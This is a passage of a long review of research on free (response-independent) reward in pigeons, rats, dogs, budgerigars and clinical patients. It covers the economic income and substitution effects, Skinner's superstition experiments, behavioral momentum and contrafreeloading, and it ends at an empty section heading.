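Economists describe the same situation in terms of labor and income. Kagel, Battalio and Green (2010), in *Labor-supply behavior I*, note that B. F. Skinner compared ratio schedules to piecework in 1953. A pigeon that must peck 50 times for a few seconds of grain earns a wage for each peck, and free food is like income from an inheritance.

In the economic theory of labor supply, a worker chooses between income and leisure. Unearned income lets a worker have more of both, so most people with more of it will work less even if their wage stays the same. Economists call this the income effect. A lower wage reduces the earnings lost by taking an hour off, which gives workers a reason to work less. This is the substitution effect. But a wage cut also makes workers poorer, which gives them a reason to work more, so an experimenter who only lowers the wage cannot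 isolate the substitution effect.

Green, Kagel and Battalio (1987), in *Consumption–leisure tradeoffs in pigeons*, separated the effects in pigeons working on random-ratio schedules, in which every peck has the same chance of producing food. They halved the length of each food delivery and added enough free food that a bird pecking at its old rate would get as much food as before.

Suppose a pigeon pecks 5,000 times in a session and gets 100 four-second food deliveries, or 400 seconds of eating. After the change, 5,000 pecks earn only 200 seconds, but free food provides another 200. If the bird now pecks only 3,000 times, it earns 120 seconds and gets 320 in total. Before the change, 3,000 pecks would have earned only 240. The bird can still get as much food as before for the same work, but it loses half as much food for each peck it skips.

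The pigeons pecked less and ate less. Pecking fell more when the wage was already low, that is, when the schedule required more pecks for each reward. Green and colleagues compare the arrangement to a negative income tax, a policy that guarantees people some income but reduces the payment as they earn more.

Satiation in its simplest form cannot explain this result, because the birds that slowed down were eating less than before. The contingency view can, because each peck now added only half as much food. The wage in the economic account is nearly equal to the contingency multiplied by the size of the reward. An animal that responds to its wage must therefore be sensitive in some way to how much food its actions add, even if it does not realize that it controls anything. The economic account thus also predicts that an animal will stop working if the wage falls to zero, unless it likes the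 work. Like Herrnstein's equation, it has difficulty explaining animals that continue.

The economic account adds an income effect to the contingency view. Imam (1993), in *Response-reinforcer independence and the economic continuum*, gave three pigeons food for every 50 pecks and supplied additional food on a separate schedule. The additional food was free in some conditions and required a single well-timed peck in others. The birds tended to peck more as the additional food became rarer, whether or not it was free. The amount of food they received for 50 pecks was constant, so the change looks like an effect of income.

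Imam also varied what the birds could eat outside the session. In an open economy, the experimenter feeds the animal after the session, even if it earned little. In a closed economy, the animal gets all its food during the session and goes hungry if it stops working. Imam's one-hour sessions, followed by a meal, were closer to an open economy, and the four-hour sessions, with no meal afterward, were closer to a closed one. Imam argued that open and closed economies are two ends of a continuum and proposed placing each condition on it by how independent the animal's food was of its responses.

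Most laboratory studies of instrumental behavior use open economies, in which animals are also fed after the session, so the animals already receive some free food before the experimenter adds any free pellets. In closed economies, where animals must earn all their food, they often work harder when each reward requires more responses, because they have no other way to maintain their food supply. Herrnstein's equation predicts the opposite, since a fall in the reward rate *R* always reduces the response rate *B*. The equation was fitted to hungry pigeons in open economies and may not hold in closed ones.

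### Free reward as a treatment

Clinicians have tested noncontingent reinforcement on people for decades. Most of the patients have developmental disabilities and hurt themselves or attack others. The clinician first finds out which reward maintains the behavior, usually by trying different consequences in turn and seeing which one makes the behavior more frequent. The reward is often attention from other people or escape from a task. The clinician then delivers that reward at set times, regardless of what the patient does.

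Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an early study by Vollmer and colleagues of three women who injured themselves because doing so brought attention. The therapists gave them attention at regular intervals and withheld it after self-injury. All three injured themselves less.

The treatment generally works well. Richman and colleagues combined the results of many single-case studies, which compare each patient's behavior with and without treatment. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the average effect in that analysis was *d* = −1.58, meaning that problem behavior fell by about 1.6 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but single-case studies tend to give larger values than comparisons between groups, so it is not directly comparable with effects from ordinary clinical trials.

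Published cases may also be unusually successful ones. To avoid this bias, Phillips and colleagues reported 27 consecutive applications regardless of outcome, in patients aged 5 to 33 (*Noncontingent reinforcement for the treatment of severe problem behavior*, 2017). The treatment was effective in 14 of the 15 applications where other people's reactions maintained the behavior. It was less reliable when the behavior seemed to be its own reward, for example because the sensation was pleasant, and therapists had to add other treatments in five of nine such applications. The difference makes sense because a therapist can give attention on a schedule but often cannot supply the sensation. Much of the evidence also comes from highly controlled conditions and may not represent everyday settings, a limitation that *Applying Standards of Effectiveness to Noncontingent Reinforcement* examines in studies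 from 1993 to 2017.

The treatment has also worked in some pet dogs. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019), in *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, studied five dogs that jumped up on their owners. In three-minute tests, they found that four of the dogs jumped to get a favorite object and one jumped for attention. Four owners then learned to give their dogs the reward on a timed schedule. Three of these four dogs jumped less, but the change in one of the three was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). The dog that improved most jumped less in every treatment session than in any session before treatment (*p* = 0.0003).

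### Distinguishing satiation from extinction

Behavior analysts have usually explained the treatment's effect by satiation or extinction. A child who gets plenty of attention may no longer want more. Or the child may learn that hitting no longer brings attention.

In *A method for identifying satiation versus extinction effects under noncontingent reinforcement schedules*, Kahng, Iwata and colleagues (2000) devised a test to distinguish satiation from extinction. They stopped all reward for 20 minutes after each treatment session and observed the problem behavior. If the patient had merely had enough attention, the desire for it should return when the supply stopped, and the behavior should temporarily return too. If extinction had occurred, the behavior should stay low, since it had earned nothing during treatment and still earned nothing.

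The participants were three people with developmental disabilities who injured themselves or were aggressive. The treatment reduced problem behavior in all three. Some results appeared to fit satiation and others extinction, and in one person the explanation seemed to change during treatment. This change would make sense if frequent rewards satisfied the person at first and extinction took over as the therapist made the rewards less frequent. In the meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, making the rewards less frequent typically caused a modest, temporary increase in problem behavior.

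The results are mixed for the contingency view. Responding does not affect reward during treatment or in the 20 minutes afterward, so someone who has learned this should not start responding again when the free reward stops. The contingency view therefore predicts that the behavior will stay low. If it returns, this suggests that some other influence was suppressing it.

But the return of the behavior does not prove that this influence was satiation, because free reward may also have kept the person occupied. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a study by Fisher and colleagues in which problem behavior was rare while the free reward was available and more common in the gaps between deliveries. Epstein and Skinner's pigeons pecked rapidly again when free food stopped, which would count as a case of satiation by the same test. Returning hunger could explain this, but so could a change in what the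 birds were doing or expecting. A low rate is ambiguous too, because someone who has had a great deal of attention may not want more within 20 minutes.

### Treatment with a different reward

Some clinical treatments reduce problem behavior even though the behavior is still rewarded. In a study by Lomas and colleagues, three boys with autism and other developmental disabilities behaved badly to get out of tasks. During treatment, bad behavior still earned a 20-second break, but the therapist also gave the boys a favorite snack and brief praise every 15 seconds, whatever they did. All three behaved better and did more of what the therapist asked.

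Extinction cannot explain Lomas's result, because problem behavior still earned a break. Satiation with the original reward can't either, since the boys received no free breaks. The contingency between problem behavior and breaks had not weakened either. Other studies have found similar effects. In the meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, rewards unrelated to the cause of the problem behavior were only slightly less effective than the reward that had maintained it, and Phillips and colleagues found the two kinds equally effective.

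Herrnstein's equation predicts such results because it adds up rewards of all kinds. A snack every 15 seconds is 240 snacks an hour. If a snack were worth as much as a break, and the other numbers were the same as in the first example, *Rₑ* would rise from 20 to 260 and the rate of bad behavior would fall from 75 to about 19. The calculation is only illustrative, because nobody knows how many breaks a snack is worth to a particular boy. McDowell (1982), in *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect*, argues that the equation should lead therapists to consider all the rewards in a patient's surroundings, not only those that follow the problem behavior.

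The snacks may also have made the tasks less unpleasant and a break from them less attractive. That would be a kind of satisfaction with the situation rather than with the reward that problem behavior earned. Either explanation fits the observation that problem behavior often falls as soon as treatment begins, before the patient has had much chance to learn about contingency. Fritz and colleagues (2017), in *Noncontingent reinforcement without extinction plus differential reinforcement of alternative behavior*, saw a similarly quick improvement in five people with autism who received a reward every 30 seconds while problem behavior could still earn it.

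Ingvarsson and Fernandez favor another explanation, based on William Baum's work, in which food and other events important for survival directly prompt the activities that usually go with them. In one of Ingvarsson's studies, giving food at the start of each task made participants more cooperative, even though problem behavior still got them out of the task. Because the food came first, it could not have rewarded cooperation on that task. Ingvarsson and Fernandez suggest that food had accompanied cooperation in the past and had come to prompt it. On this explanation, free reward reduces a response when it prompts some other activity, but a response that no longer earns anything can continue if the free reward prompts it, as social attention may do with an infant's vocalizations.

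## The view that free reward keeps existing behavior going

A response that no longer earns food usually lasts longer when food comes free than when food stops. Boakes (1973), in *Response decrements produced by extinction and by response-independent reinforcement*, found that pigeons' pecking fell faster when food stopped than when it came free. The website Behaviorist Book Club describes a 1972 experiment with three rats that slowed down but kept pressing when food was free, and almost stopped when there was none. Free food must therefore support responding in some way, even while reducing it, because if it only satisfied or distracted the animal, the response should disappear at least as fast as it does without food.

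### Accidental reward

The oldest explanation is that free food rewards responses by accident. Its best-known evidence is Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), in which pigeons received food every 15 seconds whatever they did. Skinner kept the birds at 75 percent of their normal weight and tested them for a few minutes a day. Six of them developed odd actions so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

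In Skinner's explanation, each accidental reward makes another more likely. But most repetitions of an action bring nothing, so this works only if the accidental rewards strengthen the action more than the unrewarded repetitions weaken it. Skinner expected short intervals between feedings to work best, because a pigeon that has just eaten is always near the hopper and behaves in much the same way each time, whereas ten seconds later it could be anywhere. He found that a 15-second interval was much more effective than a one-minute interval. Once an action was established, he could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept up a high rate with food only every two minutes.

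Herrnstein argued that accidental reward keeps an established response going. Suppose free food arrives every 30 seconds and rewards a press only if the press came within the preceding second. If a rat presses at random moments *x* times a minute, the chance of at least one press in that second is 1 − e^(−*x*/60). At 30 presses a minute, the chance is 39 percent, or about 47 accidental rewards an hour. At 10 presses a minute the rat gets about 18 an hour, and at 3 a minute about 6. Accidental rewards become rarer as the rat slows down, so the account can explain both why responding continues for a while under free food and why it eventually fades.

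Skinner's most detailed evidence came from a bird that hopped from its right foot to its left. After Skinner turned off the clock that timed the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping came back when food began to arrive once a minute again. Skinner then extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food, but now the bird walked around the cage and never returned to hopping. One would expect such a switch if chance selects the action. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that almost everything else in Skinner's paper is anecdotal, since it presents a recorded count only for this bird's hops.

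### What pigeons do between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) later watched the birds more systematically in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. An observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 kinds of behavior occurred. Four pigeons got two seconds of access to free grain 64 times a session, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds.

Soon after eating, the birds turned in quarter circles, flapped their wings or stepped sideways along the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag called these "interim activities". They differed from bird to bird, as Skinner's account would predict, but food rarely followed them, so accidental reward could hardly have produced them. When food came every 12 seconds, the birds switched after six to eight seconds to a "terminal response", which continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, the terminal response eventually became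 pecking at the wall around the feeder.

Scott pointed out that food had at first followed other actions more often than pecking. In three of the four birds, the main such action was holding the head in the feeder opening. One bird almost completely stopped doing this between the seventh and eighth sessions and began to peck instead.

The birds' pecking also varied with the chance of food from moment to moment. On the irregular schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the last feeding, so a bird that had not been fed by the 13th second had to wait until the 21st. Two birds pecked slightly less during this wait, and one of them briefly went back to turning in quarter circles. Staddon and Simmelhag compared the pecking to classical conditioning, with the passage of time as the signal and pecking as the response that food itself evokes. They did not think the comparison covered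 every case. It does not explain why the birds aimed at the wall, and one bird kept its head in the feeder for many sessions before it pecked.

Staddon and Simmelhag also compared free food with food that required a peck at a lighted key. The birds pecked about as often in both conditions, but their pecks landed in more varied places when the food was free. They suggest that on interval schedules the requirement to peck may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks. If they are right, some of the decline in key pecks that Herrnstein and others recorded may have occurred because the birds were pecking elsewhere.

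In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas tried to find out why Skinner's pigeons had behaved so differently from Staddon and Simmelhag's. Their first experiment returned to Skinner's timing, with five seconds of food every 15 seconds, and put four pigeons in a larger chamber. Observers noted every three seconds what each bird was doing. The pattern of circling away from the hopper wall and returning to it appeared within the first two sessions, and none of the birds pecked the wall. The birds performed most of the actions Skinner had listed, including the turns, sidesteps and pendulum swings of the head, but as parts of a sequence they all shared, whereas Skinner had reported them as separate habits of individual birds.

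Their later experiments tested how far reward could alter this pattern. In one, a bird lost its food if it was near the hopper during the last three seconds of the interval. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the birds tended to go to the wall anyway, as did birds that had first learned to peck or turn. Moving the hopper had a larger effect. When Timberlake and Lucas put it in the floor, in the middle of a large chamber, the birds stopped moving along the wall and circled, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain. They concluded that free food evokes parts of a species' normal search for food, and that the surroundings determine which parts. Pecking is one of them, but they saw it only in some strains of pigeon and after long training.

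The same explanation fits other species. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behave much like pigeons when food is free, while chickens scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when they feed. People do not readily form superstitions in such experiments either. In a study by Ono, 20 students could operate three levers while rewards came on a timer, and only three developed a consistent ritual.

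Skinner never withdrew the original observation. In a later passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he recalls using it as a lecture demonstration and promises "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning an action whose form nobody can predict. But Staddon and Simmelhag, and Timberlake and Lucas, found that an observer could predict the form quite well after watching a few birds.

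Free food could still accidentally reward a response that an animal has already learned to make for food, but the evidence for this is also limited. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that such effects are rare and short-lived. They add that several early studies in which pigeons kept pecking when food was free used colored or flashing lights, which could themselves have prompted the pecking.

### Food as a signal to respond

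Robert Rescorla and J. C. Skucy proposed that free food can keep a response going without accidentally rewarding it. In four experiments with 127 rats, published in 1969, they found that lever pressing declined more slowly when free pellets arrived than when none did. This was true even when each press postponed the next pellet, which prevented pellets from arriving just after a press and rewarding it by accident.

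Rescorla and Skucy suggested that food had become a signal to press. During training, a rat eats a pellet, returns to the lever, and earns more food by pressing, so pellets come to signal that pressing will produce food. In extinction, the experimenter removes this signal along with the reward, and the rat slows down quickly. When food is free, the pellets continue to prompt pressing even though pressing no longer produces them.

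If pellets are a signal, they should also revive pressing that has already stopped. *Antecedent reinforcement schedule training and operant response reinstatement in rats* (Franks and Lattal, 1976) reviews several experiments in which they did. R. L. Reid reported in 1957 that free food revived an extinguished response but flashing lights and buzzers did not reliably do so, which means that interruption alone was not enough. Rescorla and Skucy found that free pellets revived more pressing in rats that had earned their pellets during training than in rats that had received them free, which suggests that the effect depends on what food had previously signaled to the rat.

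Franks and Lattal then tested whether free pellets would revive different amounts of pressing after different kinds of training. They trained three rats on two schedules, one at a time. One schedule delivered food after every 20th press on average and produced fast pressing. The other delivered food only for a press that followed at least 30 seconds without one, so the rats pressed slowly. After each kind of training, Franks and Lattal stopped the food until a rat had made fewer than 25 presses an hour in five sessions in a row, and then gave free pellets every 30 seconds. They held back the first pellet until the rat had gone at least 10 minutes without a press. With free pellets, all three rats pressed more after fast training than after slow training, and they did so again when Franks and Lattal repeated the sequence.

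Accidental reward cannot easily explain the difference, because the rats were hardly pressing in either condition when the free pellets began. A change in how often food came cannot explain it either. The free pellets came less often than the pellets the rats had earned by pressing fast, but more often than those they had earned by pressing slowly. If the rats had been reacting to the change, they should have pressed more after slow training.

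Skinner's hopping pigeon may be another case. The bird had hardly hopped in the 20 minutes before food returned, so the first delivery probably did not follow a hop. Yet hopping increased slightly after that delivery and more after the second. Accidental reward could have maintained the hopping once it resumed, but something else must have restarted it.

The signal should gradually lose its meaning, because presses after free pellets no longer bring more food. In Franks and Lattal's experiment, pressing did generally decline, both within and across sessions. They doubt that the signal accounts for everything, citing Rescorla and Skucy's fourth experiment. Carlson and Riccio (1976), in *Experience with the reinforcer and the preference for earned rather than free reinforcers in rats*, reason that if the original food is a signal, free food of an unfamiliar kind should do less to keep an old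 response going. Habit could also keep a rat pressing for a time, but would not by itself explain why rats press longer with free food than with none.

### Free food during training

In all of these experiments, free food came after the animal had learned to respond for food. John Nevin and colleagues studied what happens when an animal gets free food while it is still earning food, and something then disrupts the response.

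In *Alternative reinforcement increases resistance to change* (Nevin, Tota and colleagues, 1990), pigeons pecked a key that was red for some periods and green for others. In one condition, detailed in *Behavioral Momentum Theory* (Podlesnik and DeLeon, 2015), pecks earned about 60 rewards an hour on either color, but the birds also got free food while the key was red, which gave them roughly five times as much food on red as on green. The birds pecked more slowly on red, as the contingency view and Herrnstein's equation both predict. When the experimenters either fed the birds before the session or stopped all food, pecking fell faster on green and eventually dropped below the rate on red.

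A second experiment replaced the free food with food that the birds earned by pecking another key. In one condition, pigeons earned 15 rewards an hour on the right key and 45 on the left. In the others, the left key gave no rewards and the right key gave either 15 or 60 an hour. The birds pecked the right key most slowly when the left key also gave rewards. Yet their pecking on the right key was then about as persistent as when that key alone gave 60 an hour, and more persistent than when it alone gave 15.

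Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, explain these results by comparing behavior to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to disruption as its mass. On this view, response rate depends on how responses are related to rewards, while resistance to disruption depends on how much reward the animal gets in the situation, whether or not the animal earns it. Free food can therefore lower the rate of a response while making it more persistent.

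The simplest version of the theory is the equation

log(*B*ₓ/*B*₀) = −*x*/*r*ᵇ

where *B*₀ is the rate of responding before the disruption, *B*ₓ is the rate during it, *x* is the strength of the disruption, and *r* is the total number of rewards an hour, including free ones. The exponent *b* measures how strongly persistence depends on reward, and experiments put it at about 0.5.

The slower response can become the faster one during a disruption. In the example of Herrnstein's equation, a pigeon earning 60 rewards an hour pecked 75 times a minute, or 43 times a minute when it also got 60 free rewards an hour. Suppose that each step in a disruption halves the pigeon's pecking when it gets no free rewards.

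| Strength of disruption | Pecks a minute after training with earned food only | Pecks a minute after training with earned and free food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 43 |
| One step | 38 | 26 |
| Two steps | 19 | 16 |
| Three steps | 9 | 10 |
| Four steps | 5 | 6 |

Extinction is more complicated because stopping the food also changes the situation, and the change is greater for a bird that had been getting a lot of food. Fuller versions of the equation include terms for this change.

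Nevin's result has been replicated in species other than pigeons, which suggests that it doesn't depend on pigeons' tendency to peck at signals for food. Nevin and Grace cite replications with rats pressing levers, adults with intellectual disabilities who did a sorting task until the experimenters turned on a television, and college students who typed until they were given a puzzle book. Podlesnik and DeLeon add goldfish, and report that the effect also occurs when the extra reward is a different kind from the one the response earns.

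Free food can also disrupt behavior. In *Response-independent food delivery and behavioral resistance to change*, Harper (1996) trained pigeons on two alternating schedules that rewarded pecks about every two minutes, one with two seconds of food and the other with six. Harper then delivered free food during dark periods between the schedules. The birds pecked more slowly when free food came more often or lasted longer, and pecking for the smaller reward fell by a larger proportion. This suggests that free food is less disruptive to a response that earns a larger reward, but the experiment does not test whether free food during training makes a response persist.

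Even that conclusion has limits. Nevin and Grace note that free food delivered during the schedules themselves, when the animal could be responding, does not seem to disrupt the less rewarded response more than the other. Reward size may also not affect persistence in people. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (Costa, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that disrupted a computer task by making the response require more force. Larger rewards did not make people more persistent.

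A single free feeding can have the opposite effect from the one Harper found. In *Effect of a single free food presentation on extinction responding*, Reiss and Bell (2016) gave pigeons three seconds of free food 30 seconds before the first schedule period of an extinction session. The birds pecked more persistently than they did without the free food. Momentum theory treats food outside the schedule as a disruption, so it predicts less pecking. The result makes more sense if food is a signal. Free food could add little as a signal in Harper's experiment because the birds were still earning food, whereas in extinction it was the only food they got.

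Results with free food given during training also pose a problem for the theory. *Response–reinforcer dependency and resistance to change* reports three experiments with rats. In the first, the rats got food at similar rates in two situations, but in one of them a fixed share of the food was free. When that share was 90 percent, pressing was more persistent in extinction in that situation than in the one where the rats earned all their food. When it was 50 percent, there was no difference. If persistence depended only on the total amount of food, there should have been no difference at 90 percent either.

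The experimenters suggest that the decline in pressing depends on how much the relation between pressing and food changes. When presses stop producing food, the change is larger for a rat that earned all its food than for one that earned only a tenth of it. They tested this in a third experiment by making all the food free instead of stopping it. Pressing again held up better when most of the food had been free before. An animal may thus keep responding when food becomes free partly because its situation has not changed much. The experimenters say these effects are not well understood, since earlier studies had given inconsistent results.

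Greater persistence is a drawback when the response is harmful. Podlesnik and DeLeon describe a study by Ahearn and colleagues of three autistic children who made repetitive movements, apparently for the sensation. Free access to favorite items on a timed schedule usually reduced the movements. The experimenters also tested the children with a different item known to reduce the movements, sometimes just after this treatment and sometimes without it. The children moved more in the tests that followed treatment, both in absolute terms and as a proportion of their level before the test, so a lower starting level does not explain the difference.

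Responses can also recover more after training with free food. In an experiment by Podlesnik and Shahan, pigeons earned 30 rewards an hour in each of two situations and got another 180 an hour free in one of them. The experimenters then stopped all food until the birds pecked very little in either situation. They tried three ways of bringing the pecking back, including giving some food again. Each time, pecking recovered more in the situation that had included free food, although the birds had originally pecked more slowly there.

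### Suppression and loss

When an animal responds less because its reward is free, it may have lost the tendency to respond, or the free reward may be suppressing that tendency. One test is to stop the free reward without going back to rewarding responses. Responding should then recover if it was only suppressed, but stay low if the tendency was lost.

Epstein and Skinner suspected that their pigeons still pecked a little at the moving dot because free food sometimes followed a peck by chance. They presented the dot without any food, expecting the remaining pecking to disappear once these chance pairings ended, but the pecking came back.

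The birds' pecking rates in that session give a rough idea of how much pecking the free food had suppressed. The two birds regained about 60 and 40 percent of the drop in their pecking rates, even counting the first 15 minutes, when they did not peck. They had been through 13 and 11 sessions of free food by then, so the tendency to peck had survived a long period of disuse. The remaining 40 and 60 percent was not necessarily lost, because a session without food is itself extinction and would have reduced pecking anyway.

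Pigeons do not peck at just anything when free food ends. In Epstein and Skinner's second experiment, three new birds first got free food without the dot, and later got food and the dot independently of each other. They did not peck when the food stopped in either case. None of these birds resumed pecking when food ended until the experimenters had paired the dot with food and then made the two independent again. In the third experiment, two birds that had not had this earlier experience with the dot waited 8 to 20 minutes and then averaged about 99 and 86 pecks a minute.

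This result seems to conflict with the idea that food is a signal to respond, since removing the signal should reduce pecking further. The apparent conflict may come from what food had signaled in training. Epstein and Skinner's birds got food at the end of each appearance of the dot and then sat in darkness for over a minute with nothing to peck, so food signaled a pause. A rat on an ordinary lever schedule can go straight back to earning more food. Franks and Lattal's slow training is closer to the pigeons' situation, because a press within 30 seconds of the last one never earned food. Free pellets later revived less pressing after this training than after fast training. Free food may thus sustain a response that used to follow food and suppress one that did not. Epstein and Skinner say only that the return of pecking may reflect a return to the conditions of training, and that it is hard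 to specify how.

The evidence of suppression is less direct for lever presses that rats have learned to make for food. Brackney and colleagues found that rats kept starting bouts of pressing at close to the usual rate when pellets were free, which would be odd if the rats had lost the tendency to press. Nevin's experiments also show that a low response rate is a poor measure of response strength.

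But some of the decline outlasts the free food. In a test without food the next day, Natsheh and Shiflett's ordinary rats still avoided the lever whose pellets had been free. The test lasted only ten minutes, less time than Epstein and Skinner's first two birds took to resume pecking, so a longer one might have shown some recovery. However, the difference between the levers would have disappeared only if pressing had recovered more on that lever than on the other. Crimmins and colleagues also found signs that free food had weakened the association between a response and the food it earned.

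The two kinds of evidence measure different changes. Epstein and Skinner measured how much a bird pecked, and much of the decline they saw was suppression, at least in the birds whose pecking returned. The choice tests measured which of two responses a rat preferred, and found a more lasting loss of preference for a response that no longer affected reward. No experiment described here measured both changes in the same animals, so it is unknown how much each contributes to an ordinary decline in lever pressing.

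## Animals that work for food they could have for free

In contrafreeloading, an animal works for food it could have for free. The work still produces food, unlike responding when food is delivered on a timer. In experiments, many animals will do some work when they don't have to, but far fewer have shown that they prefer it. Popular accounts go further than this evidence and conclude that animals would rather work than be fed.

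### Jensen's rats

G. D. Jensen drew attention to the behavior in 1963 with a large experiment, described in *A review of researches on animal's "work"* (Mishima, 2016). Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever that gave one pellet per press, randomly assigning each rat to a group that made 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 rewarded presses. Jensen then put a dish of 250 pellets in the box and measured how much each rat ate from the dish and how much it earned by pressing. Forty-four percent of the rats earned more than half of what they ate.

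More than half of these rats did not prefer pressing to freeloading, although Jensen concluded that rats do. Taylor (1972), in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon*, points out that the only rats to earn most of their food were the group that had made 1,280 rewarded presses in training, while the groups with 640 or fewer did not. Jensen also gave each rat just one day to choose, and the dish of free food was new to it.

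Taylor gave 25 hungry rats more time. They earned 1,000 pellets at one press each, spent a day eating from the dish with the lever covered, and then had both the lever and the dish for 20 minutes a day over 15 days. On the first day they took slightly more than half of their pellets from the dish, and that share rose over the following days. Only three of the 25 preferred to earn their food. Those three began pressing almost as soon as they entered the box, while the others pressed mostly later in the session.

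Taylor repeated the procedure with water and 25 thirsty rats. By the end they took about 95 percent of their water from the dish, and none preferred to press. The comparison with food isn't quite fair, though, because each press delivered only a hundredth of a milliliter. In *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973) found that most rats, but not all, preferred free food.

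### Willingness, preference and work that earns nothing

Taylor complained mainly that other researchers had confused willingness to work with a preference for working. An animal is willing to work if it earns any food while free food remains. It prefers to work if it earns more than half of its food, or if it usually chooses to work first.

Even a willingness to work for food that is available for free needs explaining, since an animal that only saved effort would never show it. But this willingness is easy to find, because an animal that sometimes goes to the wrong feeder by mistake will look willing to work.

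A much stronger claim is that animals like the work itself. If so, they should keep working when it yields no food. Neuringer (1969) came close to this view in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*. Pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets while the same food was freely available. Neuringer concluded that the act of producing food can itself be rewarding.

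However, the animals soon stopped responding when their responses no longer produced food, even though the free food was still there. Mishima describes a similar result in pigeons that could eat from the feeder at any time. They pecked much less once pecks produced nothing at all, although a light that had accompanied food during training could keep some pecking going.

When animals work for food even though free food is available, their responses still produce food. This behavior, called contrafreeloading, can't explain why rats and pigeons keep responding for a while after their food starts arriving on a timer, since those responses produce nothing. An animal that presses beside a dish of free food but stops once pressing is useless is behaving as the contingency view expects, even though it isn't saving effort.

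Contrafreeloading alone is weak evidence of compulsion, because when ordinary rats press beside free food, their pressing still depends on the outcome. Some neuroscientists nevertheless treat contrafreeloading as a sign of compulsion. *Higher levels of D2R and D3R in the frontal–striatal regions are associated* (2025) used it this way in 17 rats, nine of which had received morphine. The rats could press for sugar water or drink it from a bottle, and the experimenters used the results to measure how compulsively each rat sought reward.

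Animals can also begin to work without earlier training. In *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (1976), Coburn and Tarte raised eight rats in either bare or enriched cages for 39 days after weaning. The rats then lived for 25 or 30 days in boxes where they could get pellets free or by pressing. Those from bare cages quickly learned to press and came to prefer earned pellets, while those from enriched cages did not learn to press.

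The difference between the cages is uncertain because there were only eight rats, and an earlier experiment that Mishima describes found a different pattern. In that experiment, rats from ordinary cages and from cages with running wheels earned a lot of their food, while rats from the barest and the richest cages ate mostly free food. The experimenters suspected that the results depended on how much the test box differed from the cage a rat was used to.

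### Effort, hunger and training

When rats do prefer earned food to free food, the preference disappears as the work gets harder. Carder and Berkowitz (1970), in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food*, found that rats preferred earned pellets when each one took one or two presses, but preferred free pellets when an earned one took ten. Mishima cites several later studies with similar results.

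Ten presses also take longer than one, so the rats may have been avoiding the wait as much as the effort. Devendra Singh made the waits more equal in an experiment that Mishima also describes. Rats could move between two connected boxes. In one they pressed a lever for food, and in the other food came on a timer, at intervals matched to the average time they took to earn it. The rats preferred the box with the lever, and it made no difference whether a pellet took 1, 3 or 11 presses.

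But when M. J. Morgan used a similar apparatus with interval schedules, rats preferred the food on the timer. Mishima cautions that in both experiments, an animal that chooses the timer isn't necessarily choosing to do less. Food on a timer often prompts activity of its own, as it did in Skinner's pigeons.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, varied the effort that 12 budgerigars needed to reach grain. The birds chose between two transparent containers at a time. The grain was either uncovered, under wood shavings, or under shavings and a sheet of plastic wrap that the bird had to pierce. Having to move shavings hardly deterred the birds, but having to pierce the wrap did. Across all levels of hunger, when the other container was open, they went first to the one with shavings alone in 32 of 62 choices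 and to the wrapped one in 24 of 65.

Effort affects food choice even in roundworms about a millimeter long. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025), worms chose between ordinary bacteria and elongated ones, which were equally nutritious but harder to eat. The worms preferred the ordinary bacteria when densities were equal, but preferred the elongated bacteria when those were twice as dense. Because the worms gained more food for the extra effort, this was not a test of contrafreeloading.

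The evidence on hunger is less consistent. *Free food or earned food?* concludes that animals of many species prefer to work unless they are quite hungry, and hunger reduced contrafreeloading in most experiments in Mishima's review. Taylor's observation that most rats pressed more as the session went on is consistent with this, since they had gone 23 hours without food and were becoming less hungry as they ate. But in one experiment with seven levels of food deprivation, rats ate more earned food the longer they had gone without food.

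Some of the disagreement may come from whether earned food is measured as an amount or as a share of all food eaten. Suppose a rat eats 100 pellets and earns 50 of them. If hunger makes it eat 200 and earn 80 of them, it earns more food, but its earned share falls from 50 to 40 percent. Hunger would then seem to increase contrafreeloading when measured by amount and reduce it when measured by share.

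After four or eight hours without food, the budgerigars spent a smaller share of their time at the wrapped container, the harder task, when the other container was open. Hunger had no significant effect on the time they spent at the shavings, the easier task, when the alternative was open, or on which container they visited first. The birds ignored both containers in 16 of 72 trials without food deprivation, 5 of 72 after four hours and none after eight. Testing animals that aren't hungry may therefore favor contrafreeloading, but it also leaves more trials in which the animal makes no choice.

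Training had a clear effect in Jensen's experiment, though Taylor's rats increasingly chose the dish even after 1,000 rewarded presses. The effect is weaker in other animals. Six of the budgerigars practiced with the covered containers for a week. When the alternative was shavings, they spent a larger share of their time at the wrapped container than untrained birds did, but practice made no significant difference when the alternative was open.

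Practice may also have made the work easier rather than more attractive. When birds tried the wrapped container, untrained birds got no food in 27 of 37 trials, compared with 29 of 62 for trained birds. Both groups therefore spent some time working without getting food, but the trials lasted only ten minutes and the birds could see the grain, which is quite different from continuing to press a lever after learning that it no longer works.

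### Cats, dogs and other species

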